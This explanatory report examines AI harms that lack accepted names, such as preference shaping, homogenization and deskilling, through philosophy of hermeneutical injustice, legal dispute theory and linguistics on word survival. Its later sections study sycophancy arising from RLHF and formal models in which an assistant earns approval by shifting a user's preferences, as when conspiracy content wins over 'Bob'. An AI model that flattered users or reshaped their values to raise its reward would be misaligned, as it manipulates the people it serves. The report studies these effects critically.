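# Candidate AI harms that still lack an accepted name

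## What does it mean for a harm to have no accepted name?

Researchers attribute several small, slow harms to AI assistants. Users' tastes may shift over months, millions of people may write more alike, skills may fade, friendships may suffer, and minor untruths may accumulate. An accepted name is a term that researchers, institutions and the public all use with roughly the same meaning. None of these harms has one, though most have several competing names. People find it hard to complain about, study or regulate a harm that has no shared name.

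Sexual harassment is the best-known example of a harm that gained a name, and philosophers have based much of their thinking about unnamed harms on it.

### Carmita Wood and the claims official

Carmita Wood started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966 and five years later became the first woman to work as an administrative assistant there. The promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, as Clanchy recounts in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (2023). By 1974 the stress had left her with chronic pain in one arm that several doctors could not relieve. The university refused her a transfer, so she resigned and applied to the New York Department of Labor for unemployment benefits. When an official asked why she had quit, she managed to say only that her reasons were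 "personal". The department denied her claim, and her appeal failed.

In early 1975 Wood asked Lin Farley for help. Farley was a journalist and activist who taught a course on women and work at Cornell, and her students had been describing similar treatment in their own jobs. According to *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005), the women realised that they had all had such an experience and that none had ever told anyone. They planned a speak-out, a meeting at which women would testify to one another, and they needed words to advertise it. Someone suggested "sexual harassment". The phrase appears in *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, the press release that Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné issued in April 1975. On 4 May, 275 women came to the speak-out, and about twenty spoke.

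The phrase "sexual harassment" was only one cause of the legal change that followed. Women had been suing employers without it since the early 1970s, some by analogy with racial harassment. Five of the six federal district courts that issued opinions between 1974 and 1976 ruled that such conduct was not sex discrimination. Judges treated it as a personal problem unrelated to employment. The speak-outs brought press coverage, and in July 1977 a federal appeals court held in *Barnes v. Costle* that sexual harassment violated the Civil Rights Act. More than seventy courts later cited that decision. Baker thinks the activism and publicity contributed to the reversal, which seems right, but the plaintiffs and their lawyers also deserve much of the credit.

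The phrase "sexual harassment" changed what a listener was likely to conclude. *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy, 2023) adopts the philosopher Rachel Fraser's account of this, in which a concept fits a speaker's purpose to the extent that the listener readily draws the inferences the speaker needs. If Wood had told the official that the professor made her uncomfortable, the official would probably not have concluded that she had suffered a serious wrong and deserved benefits. The official would have drawn that conclusion much more readily from "the professor sexually harassed me."

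### Hermeneutical injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's encounter with the official the central example of what she calls hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation). Every society has a pool of concepts that almost anyone can use and expect others to understand. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), Fricker explains that some groups have less than a fair chance to add to this pool because they have little standing in the professions that spread concepts, such as journalism, politics, academia and law. She calls their position hermeneutical marginalisation.

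Clanchy breaks the full account into four conditions: a person has an interest in making something about themselves intelligible to somebody, the attempt fails because of a gap in the shared concepts, the gap exists because some group was marginalised in the sense just given, and the person belongs to that group. Wood's case meets all four if one accepts that the phrase was missing in 1974 because women had little say in the professions that might have supplied it.

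Fricker treats Wood as the extreme case, someone who could not make proper sense of the experience even to herself. Critics reply that a person so confused would hardly have taken the matter to a feminist discussion group. The press release of April 1975 gives them some support. In it Wood lists pinching, rubbing and leering, and calls them as intolerable at work as poor lighting or insufficient ventilation. That description is clear, though it dates from after the group had begun to talk. But she lacked a term that the Department of Labor would treat as a reason for leaving; according to Farley and colleagues, the state called her reasons "non-compelling". So sufferers may understand a harm well while the institution that could act on it has no category for it.

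Many AI harms meet the part of the definition about a missing concept. For example, a programmer might discover, after two years with a coding assistant, that she can no longer find bugs in a program without it. She has an interest in explaining this to an employer, but there is no settled term the employer would recognise.

The part about exclusion is much less clear. Heavy users of AI assistants include journalists, academics, lawyers and software engineers, who have more influence than most people over what gets named. The more likely reason for the gap is that the technology is new and its effects are slow. Fricker's original account, published in 2007, treats such cases as bad luck rather than injustice. Its example is a patient who may suffer badly for lack of a concept because medicine does not yet understand the illness.

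There are exceptions. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) applies the idea to marginalised communities, whose experiences are left out or distorted by shared concepts. Children who talk to chatbots are another plausible case, since they take almost no part in law or journalism. Clanchy argues that the victim need not belong to the excluded group. On that view, a well-placed professional could suffer an injustice if the concept was missing because nobody listened to the teenagers or low-paid workers who noticed the problem first. Someone would still have to show that this was why the concept was missing.

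### Harm, and harm too small to see

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, found that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm do not define harm. Those that do mostly follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to an interest. An interest is anything in which a person has a stake, and a setback leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Feinberg's examples of interests include intellectual acuity and a tolerable social environment, so his definition covers lost skills and damaged relationships.

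Feinberg also separates harms from wrongs, which are unjust treatment. A justified layoff harms an employee without wronging them, and an earthquake harms people though it cannot wrong anyone. This distinction is useful for AI harms because one can ask whether users are worse off before deciding whether a company is to blame.

Two of the weaknesses that Diberardino and colleagues list in this definition are important here. First, people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone may feel no setback where an outsider would see an obvious one. If an assistant has changed what a user wants, the user's satisfaction is poor evidence that nothing was lost. Second, the definition is individualistic, in that it requires a person whose interest suffered, but a loss of variety in a whole culture may leave no single member noticeably worse off.

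A diffuse harm is too small or slow to see in one interaction and shows up only across many people or a long time. As an invented example, suppose a questionnaire scores people from 0 to 100 on how ready they are to apologise after a quarrel, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ) of 20. An assistant tends to take its user's side, and each conversation about a quarrel lowers the user's score by 0.02 points. A person's mood on the day moves the score by perhaps 5 points, so neither the user nor anyone reading the transcript could notice the effect.

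After 200 such conversations, the score has fallen by 4 points, which is within the range of an ordinary bad mood. The fall is 0.2 standard deviations, an effect size (*d*) that researchers usually call small. But suppose that people apologise only when they score above 50. If scores are normally distributed, the share who apologise falls from 50% to about 42%. Among a million users, roughly 80,000 people who would have apologised no longer do, and none of them could identify the conversation that made the difference.

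With the same figures, a short experiment would miss the harm. By conventional statistical standards, a study comparing users with non-users after one conversation would need nearly 16 million people in each group to detect the effect reliably, while a study after all 200 conversations would need about 400 in each. This assumes that the small effects add up. If each one wore off by the next morning, there would be no diffuse harm. For real AI systems, whether the effects add up is often the hardest thing to establish.

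Five candidates fit this description. Preference shaping is a change in what a user wants or values, caused by interacting with an AI system. Homogenization is a loss of variety in writing, ideas or opinions across people, which can happen even while each person's text improves. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use, and the related never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Relationships may suffer when people turn to companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Finally, assistants produce many small inaccuracies and omissions in confident prose, each too slight to be worth correcting, which may together degrade what people know.

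### How assistants learn to please

Several of the proposed explanations for these harms start from the way companies train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer *A* a score *r*(*A*). In the standard version the scores predict the choices by a simple formula:

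P(a person prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This rewards whatever raters like, so it rewards accuracy only to the extent that raters notice and value it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The common explanation is that people like agreement, so RLHF rewards it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three collections of human choices and found a weaker pattern than the explanation suggests. In Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%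 of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. The cases where the user was wrong are more troubling, and the collections differ on them. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. The result seems to depend a lot on who does the rating. Even a weak preference for agreement may have some effect, since training can turn it into a general association between agreement and reward.

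Training is also not the only source of inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. This may be the more important result for harms that build up over months, because an assistant with memory has the most information about its longest-standing users.

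### Four ways to lack a name

"No accepted name" can describe four different situations, and they call for different remedies.

A harm may have no name at all. Wood was in this situation in 1974, at least in her dealings with the Department of Labor. This is rare for AI harms because researchers coin terms quickly, often before anyone has measured the harm.

A harm may lack an accepted name because several words compete for it. The effects of handing mental work to a machine have been called deskilling, cognitive offloading, cognitive debt and cognitive surrender, and it is not obvious whether these are four things or one. Even when an apt word exists, people may not use it. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, describes cases in which a distorting concept keeps people from applying an accurate one they already have. In one, people hesitated to call a student athlete a "rapist" because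 he fitted their picture of a "golden boy". The rival terms for AI harms are rarely oppressive in that way, but a word like "personalisation" can make a change in somebody's tastes sound like a service.

A harm may have a word but no agreed definition. The clearest example of such a word is sycophancy, although it names a behaviour of models and not a harm to people. It is closer to acceptance than any of the five candidates, but its meaning is still unsettled. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. The paper found so little conceptual work to draw on that it also consulted five online dictionaries. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) redefines the term as a failure at the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity, that is, between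 getting on with the user and respecting the truth.

These differences in definition change the results. Suppose a user says something correct and the assistant warmly agrees. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) would count this as sycophancy because it defines the term as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would not, since they count only agreement that the context does not warrant. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) concludes that such differences limit how far studies can be compared.

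A term can spread without an agreed definition, though. "Sexual harassment" was in newspapers and a federal appeals ruling before Farley published a definition in 1978. Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment* quotes that definition, which is roughly unsolicited male behaviour that puts a woman's sex role ahead of her function as a worker.

Lastly, a harm may have a definition but no measure. Preference shaping is easy enough to define, but to detect it in one person, a researcher would have to know what that person would have wanted without the assistant, which nobody can observe. Even sycophancy can take a lot of work to measure. To measure "inappropriate agreement", Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to sort users' claims by whether they were valid, sort the answers into seven types from strong challenge to explicit validation, and check an automated grader against human judges, who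 agreed with it on 275 of 299 examples. They were grading single answers to single messages, where a person can at least read the exchange and say whether the user was right.

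## What makes a new name for a harm last?

Most new words disappear. Five conditions seem to make it more likely that a name for a harm will survive and become an accepted one:

1. People can recognise a case of the harm.
2. The name links the harm to a familiar wrong.
3. The name covers something that existing terms clearly do not.
4. Somebody can measure the harm.
5. Some institution needs the word.

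This list is the report's own synthesis of work in philosophy, the sociology of law and linguistics. It is not an established theory, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### A new case of a familiar wrong

Maitra (2018) argues in *New Words for Old Wrongs* that when a language has no word for an experience, people fill the gap, at least at first, with a label that presents the experience as a new instance of something they already know how to judge. Maitra's two case studies are "statutory rape" and "sexual harassment". People already condemned rape and harassment, so each label only had to extend an existing judgment to new cases.

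The familiar category can be something other than a wrong, such as an illness. *Hermeneutical disarmament* (Morgan, 2024) discusses Wendy Sanford, who became depressed after giving birth in the 1960s. She and her husband attributed it to a personal deficiency until she came across the term "postpartum depression" at a workshop. The term classed her experience as an illness, and she began to stop blaming herself.

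This borrowing can mislead people, because the new cases never match the old ones exactly. Maitra argues that both labels distort people's understanding of the experiences they name. Someone who hears "statutory rape" could plausibly look for force or refusal, though the offence depends on the minor's age. Someone who hears "sexual harassment" may look for sexual desire, and so overlook a foreman who drives women out of a workshop by sabotaging their tools. Names for AI harms can mislead in the same way. If critics call a change in a user's tastes "manipulation", listeners will look for a manipulator with a plan, though there may not be one.

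People can often recognise a wrong before they have a label for it. In *Moral Emotions and Unnamed Wrongs*, Nathan argues that victims learn to recognise instances of an unnamed wrong through emotions such as indignation, and can explain it to others in the same position. The women at Cornell who compared experiences before they had a phrase for them fit this account well.

Names for diffuse harms are less likely to last, because these harms offer no single episode to be indignant about. Anyone who wants to name such a harm probably needs a case that shows the accumulated effect all at once, such as a programmer who can no longer find bugs unaided.

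### Naming, blaming and claiming

Recognising an injury is only the first step towards getting something done about it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. Naming is realising that an experience has injured you. This realisation is private and does not require a new word, though a word presumably helps. Blaming is holding a person or organisation at fault, which turns the injury into a grievance. Claiming is asking that party for a remedy, and a dispute begins if the party refuses or stalls.

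Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take trouble breathing after ten years for granted. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and grounds for compensation only when the workers began to see it as a problem. A worker who then held the employer or the insulation manufacturer responsible had moved on to blaming.

Most injuries never reach the end of this process, and most of those drop out early. People who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do. Felstiner and colleagues also require a grievance to be against someone in particular, which excludes complaints about the weather or inflation, and they require the injured person to believe that something could be done.

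People affected by diffuse AI harms can have trouble deciding whom to blame or what remedy to seek. A programmer may well blame her own laziness. If student essays become more alike, the cause is millions of separate decisions to use an assistant, each reasonable enough, and there is no obvious person to complain to. Even a user who does blame a company will struggle to say what remedy would make up for a slight change in character over two years.

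However, nearly everybody knows the word "inflation", even though it names a diffuse harm that often has no clear culprit. The word has lasted because statistical offices publish a figure for inflation that central banks and unions need. A measure and an institution can apparently partly make up for the lack of a clear wrongdoer. This is the main reason for including the fourth and fifth conditions.

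Institutions also affect what people recognise as a harm. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman talked about her successful claim against the police, who had strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the three-step framework, also found that institutions and the people with whom someone discusses a problem were particularly important. Coining a word does not produce such support by itself. The concept of sexual harassment took years to spread and find acceptance, as Bartlett (2022) notes in *Children and Marginalization*.

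### Which new words survive

Linguists have studied the survival of new words in general, though not of names for harms in particular. One of their more surprising claims is that the need for a word does little to make it succeed. In the interview *Predicting New Words*, the linguist Allan Metcalf cites a 1955 newspaper article about gaps in English, such as the lack of a dignified word for the "boyfriend" of somebody in their fifties. Half a century later, Metcalf says, every one of those gaps was still there. ("Partner" has arguably filled that one since.)

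Metcalf proposes five factors that predict success, with the acronym FUDGE:

- Frequency of use.
- Unobtrusiveness, meaning that the word does not look new or clever.
- Diversity of users and situations.
- Generation of other forms and meanings.
- Endurance of the concept.

Metcalf scores a word from 0 to 2 on each factor and uses the total to forecast whether it will last. He puts most weight on unobtrusiveness. Of the hundred words in a book of coinages by the humorist Gelett Burgess, only "blurb", which he had invented a decade earlier, entered the language. The trend forecaster Faith Popcorn had some success with "cocooning" but none with "atmosFear", her word for anxiety about pollution and attacks on air, water and food.

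Metcalf's method for predicting which new words will last is far from reliable. Metcalf admits predicting that "9/11" would not last. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Metcalf's book *Predicting New Words* (2002) also predicted that "quarterlife crisis" would fail, yet people still use the phrase. Frequency and diversity are also awkward predictors, since a successful word has both by definition.

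Studies of large text collections can partly get round this problem by measuring a word early and then following it. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2010), in *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups*, did so with two Usenet discussion groups, one about Linux with about 129,000 users and one about hip-hop with about 38,000. They wanted to separate how often people used a word from how many people used it. For each word they calculated

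*D* = (number of people who used the word) / (number expected if all the words in the group were shuffled at random)

A score of 1 means the word is as widely spread as expected by chance, and a lower score means a few people account for much of its use. In one half-year, "thanks" and "redhat" (a Linux company) each appeared about 4,100 times in the Linux group. "Thanks" scored 1.19 and "redhat" scored 0.75.

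Over the next two years, in both groups and for every starting date, words with a score of about 0.4 tended to decline, while words with a score of about 1 tended to hold steady or rise. Spread across people predicted a word's rise or decline better than spread across topics did, and both predicted it much better than frequency. Words that became more common also tended to become more concentrated, with correlations of about −0.55, which means many of the surges came from the same people repeating themselves.

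Counting mentions is an unreliable way to judge a new name. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) makes the general point that a total cannot show who has adopted a word, or whether its growth reflects broad uptake or repetition. A term for an AI harm could appear in hundreds of articles because one research group and a few columnists like it.

Altmann and colleagues also found that names of products and public figures were an exception. These names often rose from very low scores because events outside the group gave people something new to discuss. The word "ssh" spread because the secure file-transfer protocol it names was useful, whatever people thought of the word. A scandal, a lawsuit or a new product might likewise help spread the name of a harm.

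In *Making "fetch" happen*, Stewart and Eisenstein (2017) concluded that a different kind of spread matters, which they call linguistic dissemination. It is the difference between the number of distinct three-word sequences in which a word appears and the number its frequency would predict. They used 1.6 billion Reddit comments from 2013 to 2016 to compare 1,120 slang words that grew with 530 that rose and then fell. "Kinda" had high dissemination and grew, while the very similar "sorta" had low dissemination and declined.

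In a sample where half the words grew, and with frequency and social spread held constant, words in the lowest tenth for linguistic dissemination had an estimated chance of less than 40% of growing, compared with nearly 70% for words in the highest tenth. Spread across Reddit's communities had a smaller effect, and spread across individual users had less still. Words with high linguistic dissemination also survived longer. In another analysis, though, linguistic dissemination explained only 1.29% of the variation in growth over two years, compared with 0.40% for spread across users and 21.4% for initial frequency. Initial frequency mattered because rare words often changed the most.

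The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Altmann and colleagues included names and products, whose fate may depend more on social contact. Reddit consists of many separate communities, so a word with many users may still not spread to new communities.

In *From Utterances to Networks*, Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) tracked the spread of 3,965 slang terms in 54 Reddit communities. A term gained more new users when its existing users connected otherwise separate parts of the community, although the statistical evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.047). It gained fewer when its users were densely connected to those around them. People who connected separate parts of a community were also slower to adopt new terms. If this applies to academic terms, a name that is popular in one close-knit field may have trouble spreading beyond it, and the people best placed to spread it may be slow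 to adopt it.

Wang and colleagues also found that terms used in more varied contexts gained fewer new users the following month, which seems to contradict Stewart and Eisenstein, but the effect faded over the following 30 months. One explanation, from research on word learning, is that people learn a word best when they first meet it in a narrow, coherent setting and only later in varied ones. That supports the first condition. A name probably benefits from one clear case at the start and wide use afterwards.

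Early enthusiasm for a new name may not help much in predicting whether it will last. Scimex's *No cap* summarizes research on more than 650 million French tweets, in which researchers identified 400 new words and followed them for five years. The first people to adopt the words that lasted were much like those who first adopted the words that faded, and statistical differences appeared only in the later phase of spread.

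The third condition is a clear difference from existing terms. In *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues describe an old idea in linguistics, Michel Bréal's law of differentiation, which holds that when two words are too close in meaning, either they drift apart or one disappears. They infer that new words should appear where existing ones are sparse, and they found support for this in both published writing and a collection of 260 million tweets. New words also tended to appear in subjects of growing popularity. These findings are compatible with Metcalf's scepticism about gaps, since a gap may make a new word more likely to appear without guaranteeing that any particular word survives. Near-synonyms such as cognitive debt and cognitive surrender are at risk under Bréal's law unless their users can agree on different meanings for them.

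### Dark patterns, deepfakes and slop

Three recent technology terms have done better than most, and they meet the five conditions to different degrees.

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into buying or agreeing to things they did not intend. He collected examples on a website and named the main types, such as "roach motel" for a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Many people could recognise the practice from experience, and it was a new version of the familiar dishonest sales trick. For years the term circulated mostly among designers and academics. Then in 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues ran an automated search of about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on about 11% of them.

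The term "dark patterns" was also useful to lawmakers, because privacy laws rely heavily on consent and lawmakers need a way to specify which clicks don't count as consent. It entered a statute about ten years after Brignull introduced it on a website, when voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act in November 2020. The Act defines dark patterns as interfaces that substantially impair a user's autonomy or choice, and it does not recognise agreement obtained through them as consent. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on dark patterns, and the European Union adopted restrictions on them in its Digital Services Act.

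"Deepfake" took about two years to enter law. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" used deep learning to put the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos. The journalist Samantha Cole reported on them for Motherboard that December, and Reddit banned the associated forum in February 2018. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to create and publish a "deep fake video" to influence an election. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines the term and requires people who deploy such systems to disclose that the content is artificial. The word lasted partly because a single video could show the harm, people already recognized forgery and sexual humiliation as wrongs, and no existing word distinguished these videos from ordinary editing. It also spread because the software spread, as with "ssh".

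"Deepfake" has the kind of drawback that Maitra describes. It directs attention to the technique and the falsehood, while for the woman in the video the main wrong may be sexual abuse. Many campaigners therefore prefer "image-based sexual abuse". The US Take It Down Act of 2025 has "Deepfakes" in its full title, but its text prohibits publishing certain "digital forgeries". Evidently, a word can work well for publicity while drafters want a different one for the offence.

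No one person coined "slop". Forum users were applying it to AI-generated text and images by the early 2020s, and in May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison promoted it as a counterpart to "spam". It is short, old and unobtrusive, as Metcalf would recommend. Merriam-Webster chose it as the word of the year for 2025, but dictionaries record words that people already use, and Merriam-Webster did not need "slop" in the way that California needed "dark patterns". Slop has no agreed measure, and the word describes a kind of content without specifying whom it harms.

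"Workslop" is more specific. It means AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, so a colleague has to repair it. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues, from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, introduced the word in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. In their survey of 1,150 US desk workers, 40% reported receiving workslop in the previous month, and each case took nearly two hours to deal with. These figures depend on recipients' guesses about what was AI-generated. Employers have a reason to adopt the word, since they pay for the lost time, but it is only a little over a year old and could still fall out of use, as "atmosFear" did.

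A term does not seem to need a measure to become popular, since "slop" had none. Institutional need looks more important for getting a term into law. These conclusions are weak because all three terms were chosen for having succeeded, and a fair test would include forgotten names that met the same conditions. The data from Wang and colleagues have a similar problem, since they cover only slang that somebody thought worth putting in a glossary. The two terms that entered law also had an advantage over most names for diffuse harms, because a person can see a dark pattern or a deepfake in a single interaction.

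### Names that last but stop working

A word can survive but change its meaning, so that people become less able to understand or communicate what it used to name. Morgan calls this process hermeneutical disarmament.

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined "emotional labour" for the work of managing one's own feelings to produce a feeling in someone else, as when a flight attendant has to stay friendly towards an abusive passenger. Workers thanked Hochschild for naming something they did for much of the day. Popular writers now use the term for housework, childcare and listening to friends. Morgan imagines Bella, who works with customers and knows the term only in its newer sense. Bella sees her effort as good manners and her exhaustion as a sign that she is in the wrong job. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, she blames herself and never reaches a grievance.

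Morgan argues that other words may not serve her as well. A substitute may lose something, as "alert to racial injustice" loses the image of waking up that "woke" originally had. Substitutes also take work to spread, and listeners may not follow a long description. The most convincing argument is that someone who never learned the concept has nothing to describe. Morgan accepts that most changes of meaning don't cause this harm. "Meat" once meant food in general, and its narrowing harmed nobody because English still had "food".

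People sometimes change a word's meaning deliberately. The right-wing libertarian Murray Rothbard wrote with satisfaction that his side had captured the word "libertarian" from left-wing anarchists. Other words change because people find them useful and apply them more broadly. This is already happening to "slop", as players call cheap cooperative video games "friendslop" whether or not AI was used to make them.

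Diffuse harms may be especially prone to this. The psychologist Nick Haslam, whom Morgan cites, calls the spread of a term to milder cases "vertical concept creep", as when people call ordinary sadness "depression" and so make the clinical condition sound trivial. Each instance of a diffuse harm is mild, so anyone who wants attention for it has a reason to use a severe word such as "addiction" or "abuse". That would satisfy the second condition, but it would make the word somewhat less useful to people who need it for the severe case.

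Morgan usually advises coining a new term instead of taking over one that others need. In Metcalf's experience, deliberate coinages nearly always fail. The best compromise may be a compound of ordinary words, like "postpartum depression", which keeps the words' existing meanings and lets someone new to the term guess roughly what it means.

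## What is the harm when an assistant gradually changes what its user wants?

Preference shaping is probably the hardest of the five candidate harms to identify, because someone whose values have changed will judge the change by the new values. A person who has lost a skill, by contrast, can discover the loss by trying to use it.

### How training can reward a change in the user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. The process could run like this:

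1. The assistant acts. When Alice worries about her diet, it soothes her.
2. Her preferences shift, and she cares a little less about eating well.
3. The shifted preferences produce the next approval signal. Alice now rates reassurance more highly than she used to, and rates reminders about vegetables lower.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to do whatever earned approval, so it reassures her more.

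Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Nobody had to plan this, and none of the answers had to be false.

The feedback loop is most direct in recommender systems, which learn from the clicks of the same people they influence. In ordinary RLHF, the rater who approves an answer is often not the person whose tastes have changed. An assistant would be more like a recommender system if its company trained it on months of feedback from the same users.

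In standard reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every action. Alice does not fit this model because her reward function changes. Carroll and colleagues account for such changes with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. In simplified form, the reward is *R*(*a*, θ), where *a* is the system's action and θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can alter θ as well as the outside world.

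The developer then has to decide which θ does the scoring. Over *n* steps, three of the options are:

- Initial reward, the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, θ₀), which uses the preferences the person started with.
- Real-time reward, the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, θₜ), which uses the preferences the person has at each step.
- Final reward, the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ, θₙ), which uses the preferences the person ends up with.

The choice can reverse the result. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially dislikes this and scores it −100, but a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it +100. Suppose there are five rounds and Bob scores being left alone 0, whatever he believes.

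| Preferences used for scoring | Show conspiracies every round | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's starting preferences | −500 | 0 |
| Bob's changed preferences | +500 | 0 |
| Bob's preferences at each moment | +300 | 0 |

The system should leave Bob alone if judged by his starting preferences, and show him conspiracies every time if judged by his changed ones. Real-time scoring also favours the conspiracies when the interaction lasts more than two rounds, because his later approval soon makes up for his initial dislike. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for simple cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. Real-time scoring favours making the change if the changed person would give higher average scores than the original person ever could and the system plans far enough ahead.

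They compare eight ways of scoring and find serious problems with all of them. Scoring by initial reward protects Bob as he was, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and pull him back whenever he wavered. Scoring only the next step would leave the original Bob alone, but it favours clickbait, which pleases people at once and reduces their trust later. The strictest option permits only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. For Bob, only inaction qualifies.

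RLHF for language models appears under two of the eight headings, final reward and next-step scoring, so the theory matches actual training fairly loosely. If final reward describes RLHF better, that is bad for users, because it gives no weight to what they wanted before their preferences changed.

### Teachers and friends do this too

Nobody could tell from the table alone whether Bob was harmed. The numbers would be the same if the example were about a child who hates piano practice at first and comes to love it after a push from a teacher, rather than about conspiracy theories. Most people would thank the teacher. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that a different story attached to the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

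Friends often change each other's tastes, usually without asking, and institutions do so deliberately. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite moral education and public health campaigns against smoking. They argue that the aim should be to govern influence on preferences, since preventing it is implausible. A definition of the harm therefore has to separate harmful changes, such as becoming a conspiracy theorist, from harmless ones, such as becoming a pianist, and researchers have proposed several tests for doing so.

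One test is later endorsement. Kanwal and Tran would allow a policy only if the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their final preferences, stays below some threshold. This test rules out influence that the person comes to regret and permits the piano teacher's, but it also permits Bob's system, because Bob is now delighted with his conspiracy theories.

Asking the earlier self instead would protect Bob, but it would also stop people from growing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call the danger value lock-in. In their simulation, each user has an assistant that keeps an estimate *M* of the user's values *V* and pulls the user towards that estimate. The estimate updates by the rule

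*M*(next) = (1 − λ) × *M* + λ × *V*

If λ is 0.1 and the user's values have moved 10 points away from the estimate, the estimate moves only 1 point at the next update. Meanwhile, the assistant pulls the user back towards an outdated estimate of their values. The simulation is a good reason not to define the harm as any change in the user's values, though it is not evidence about real people.

Tomašev and colleagues also mention a compromise from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If we use only the first two rows of Bob's table, showing him conspiracies scores higher once the changed Bob gets more than half the weight. This approach makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it, because somebody still has to choose the weights.

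Authenticity is another possible test. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ask whether a person's value judgments are authentic to their own values, meaning deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences. By this test, a satisfied user can still be harmed, because they might sincerely endorse a judgment that came from the assistant and conflicts with what they care about most. But if the user's deep principles have slowly changed over two years, it is unclear whether the old or the new ones count as the user's own.

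### Distance from a baseline

A more measurable approach is to limit how far an assistant can move people from where they would otherwise have been. Kanwal and Tran define the divergence at time *t* as

Δ(*t*) = *d*( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

Here π is the assistant's policy, π₀ is a baseline policy, E is the expected value and *d* is some measure of distance. They then require that

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every *t*

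so that *B* is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap.

For example, suppose θ is a score from 0 to 100 for how far someone puts career ahead of family. Without the assistant, it would stay at 50. With the assistant, it is 50, 52, 54 and 56 in four successive months. The divergences are 0, 2, 4 and 6, which add up to 12. A budget of 10 for the total would rule this assistant out, and so would a cap of 5 on the divergence in any one month.

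Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula as written limits the size of the gap at any moment, so a slow drift of 6 points breaks a cap of 5 just as a sudden jump does. The formula also compares expected values. If researchers estimated these by averaging across users, an assistant that pushed half of them towards career and half towards family could score zero.

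The larger difficulty is choosing a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the way a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Kanwal and Tran think a human tutor may be a better comparison in education. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path leads to addiction or violence, since the influence may be what the person needs.

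Even the simplest baseline requires data on how much people change anyway. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes some, from 160 people who completed seven surveys about their everyday preferences over 13 weeks. A randomised trial that gave an assistant to only some participants could go further and estimate the assistant's average effect, though not its effect on any one person.

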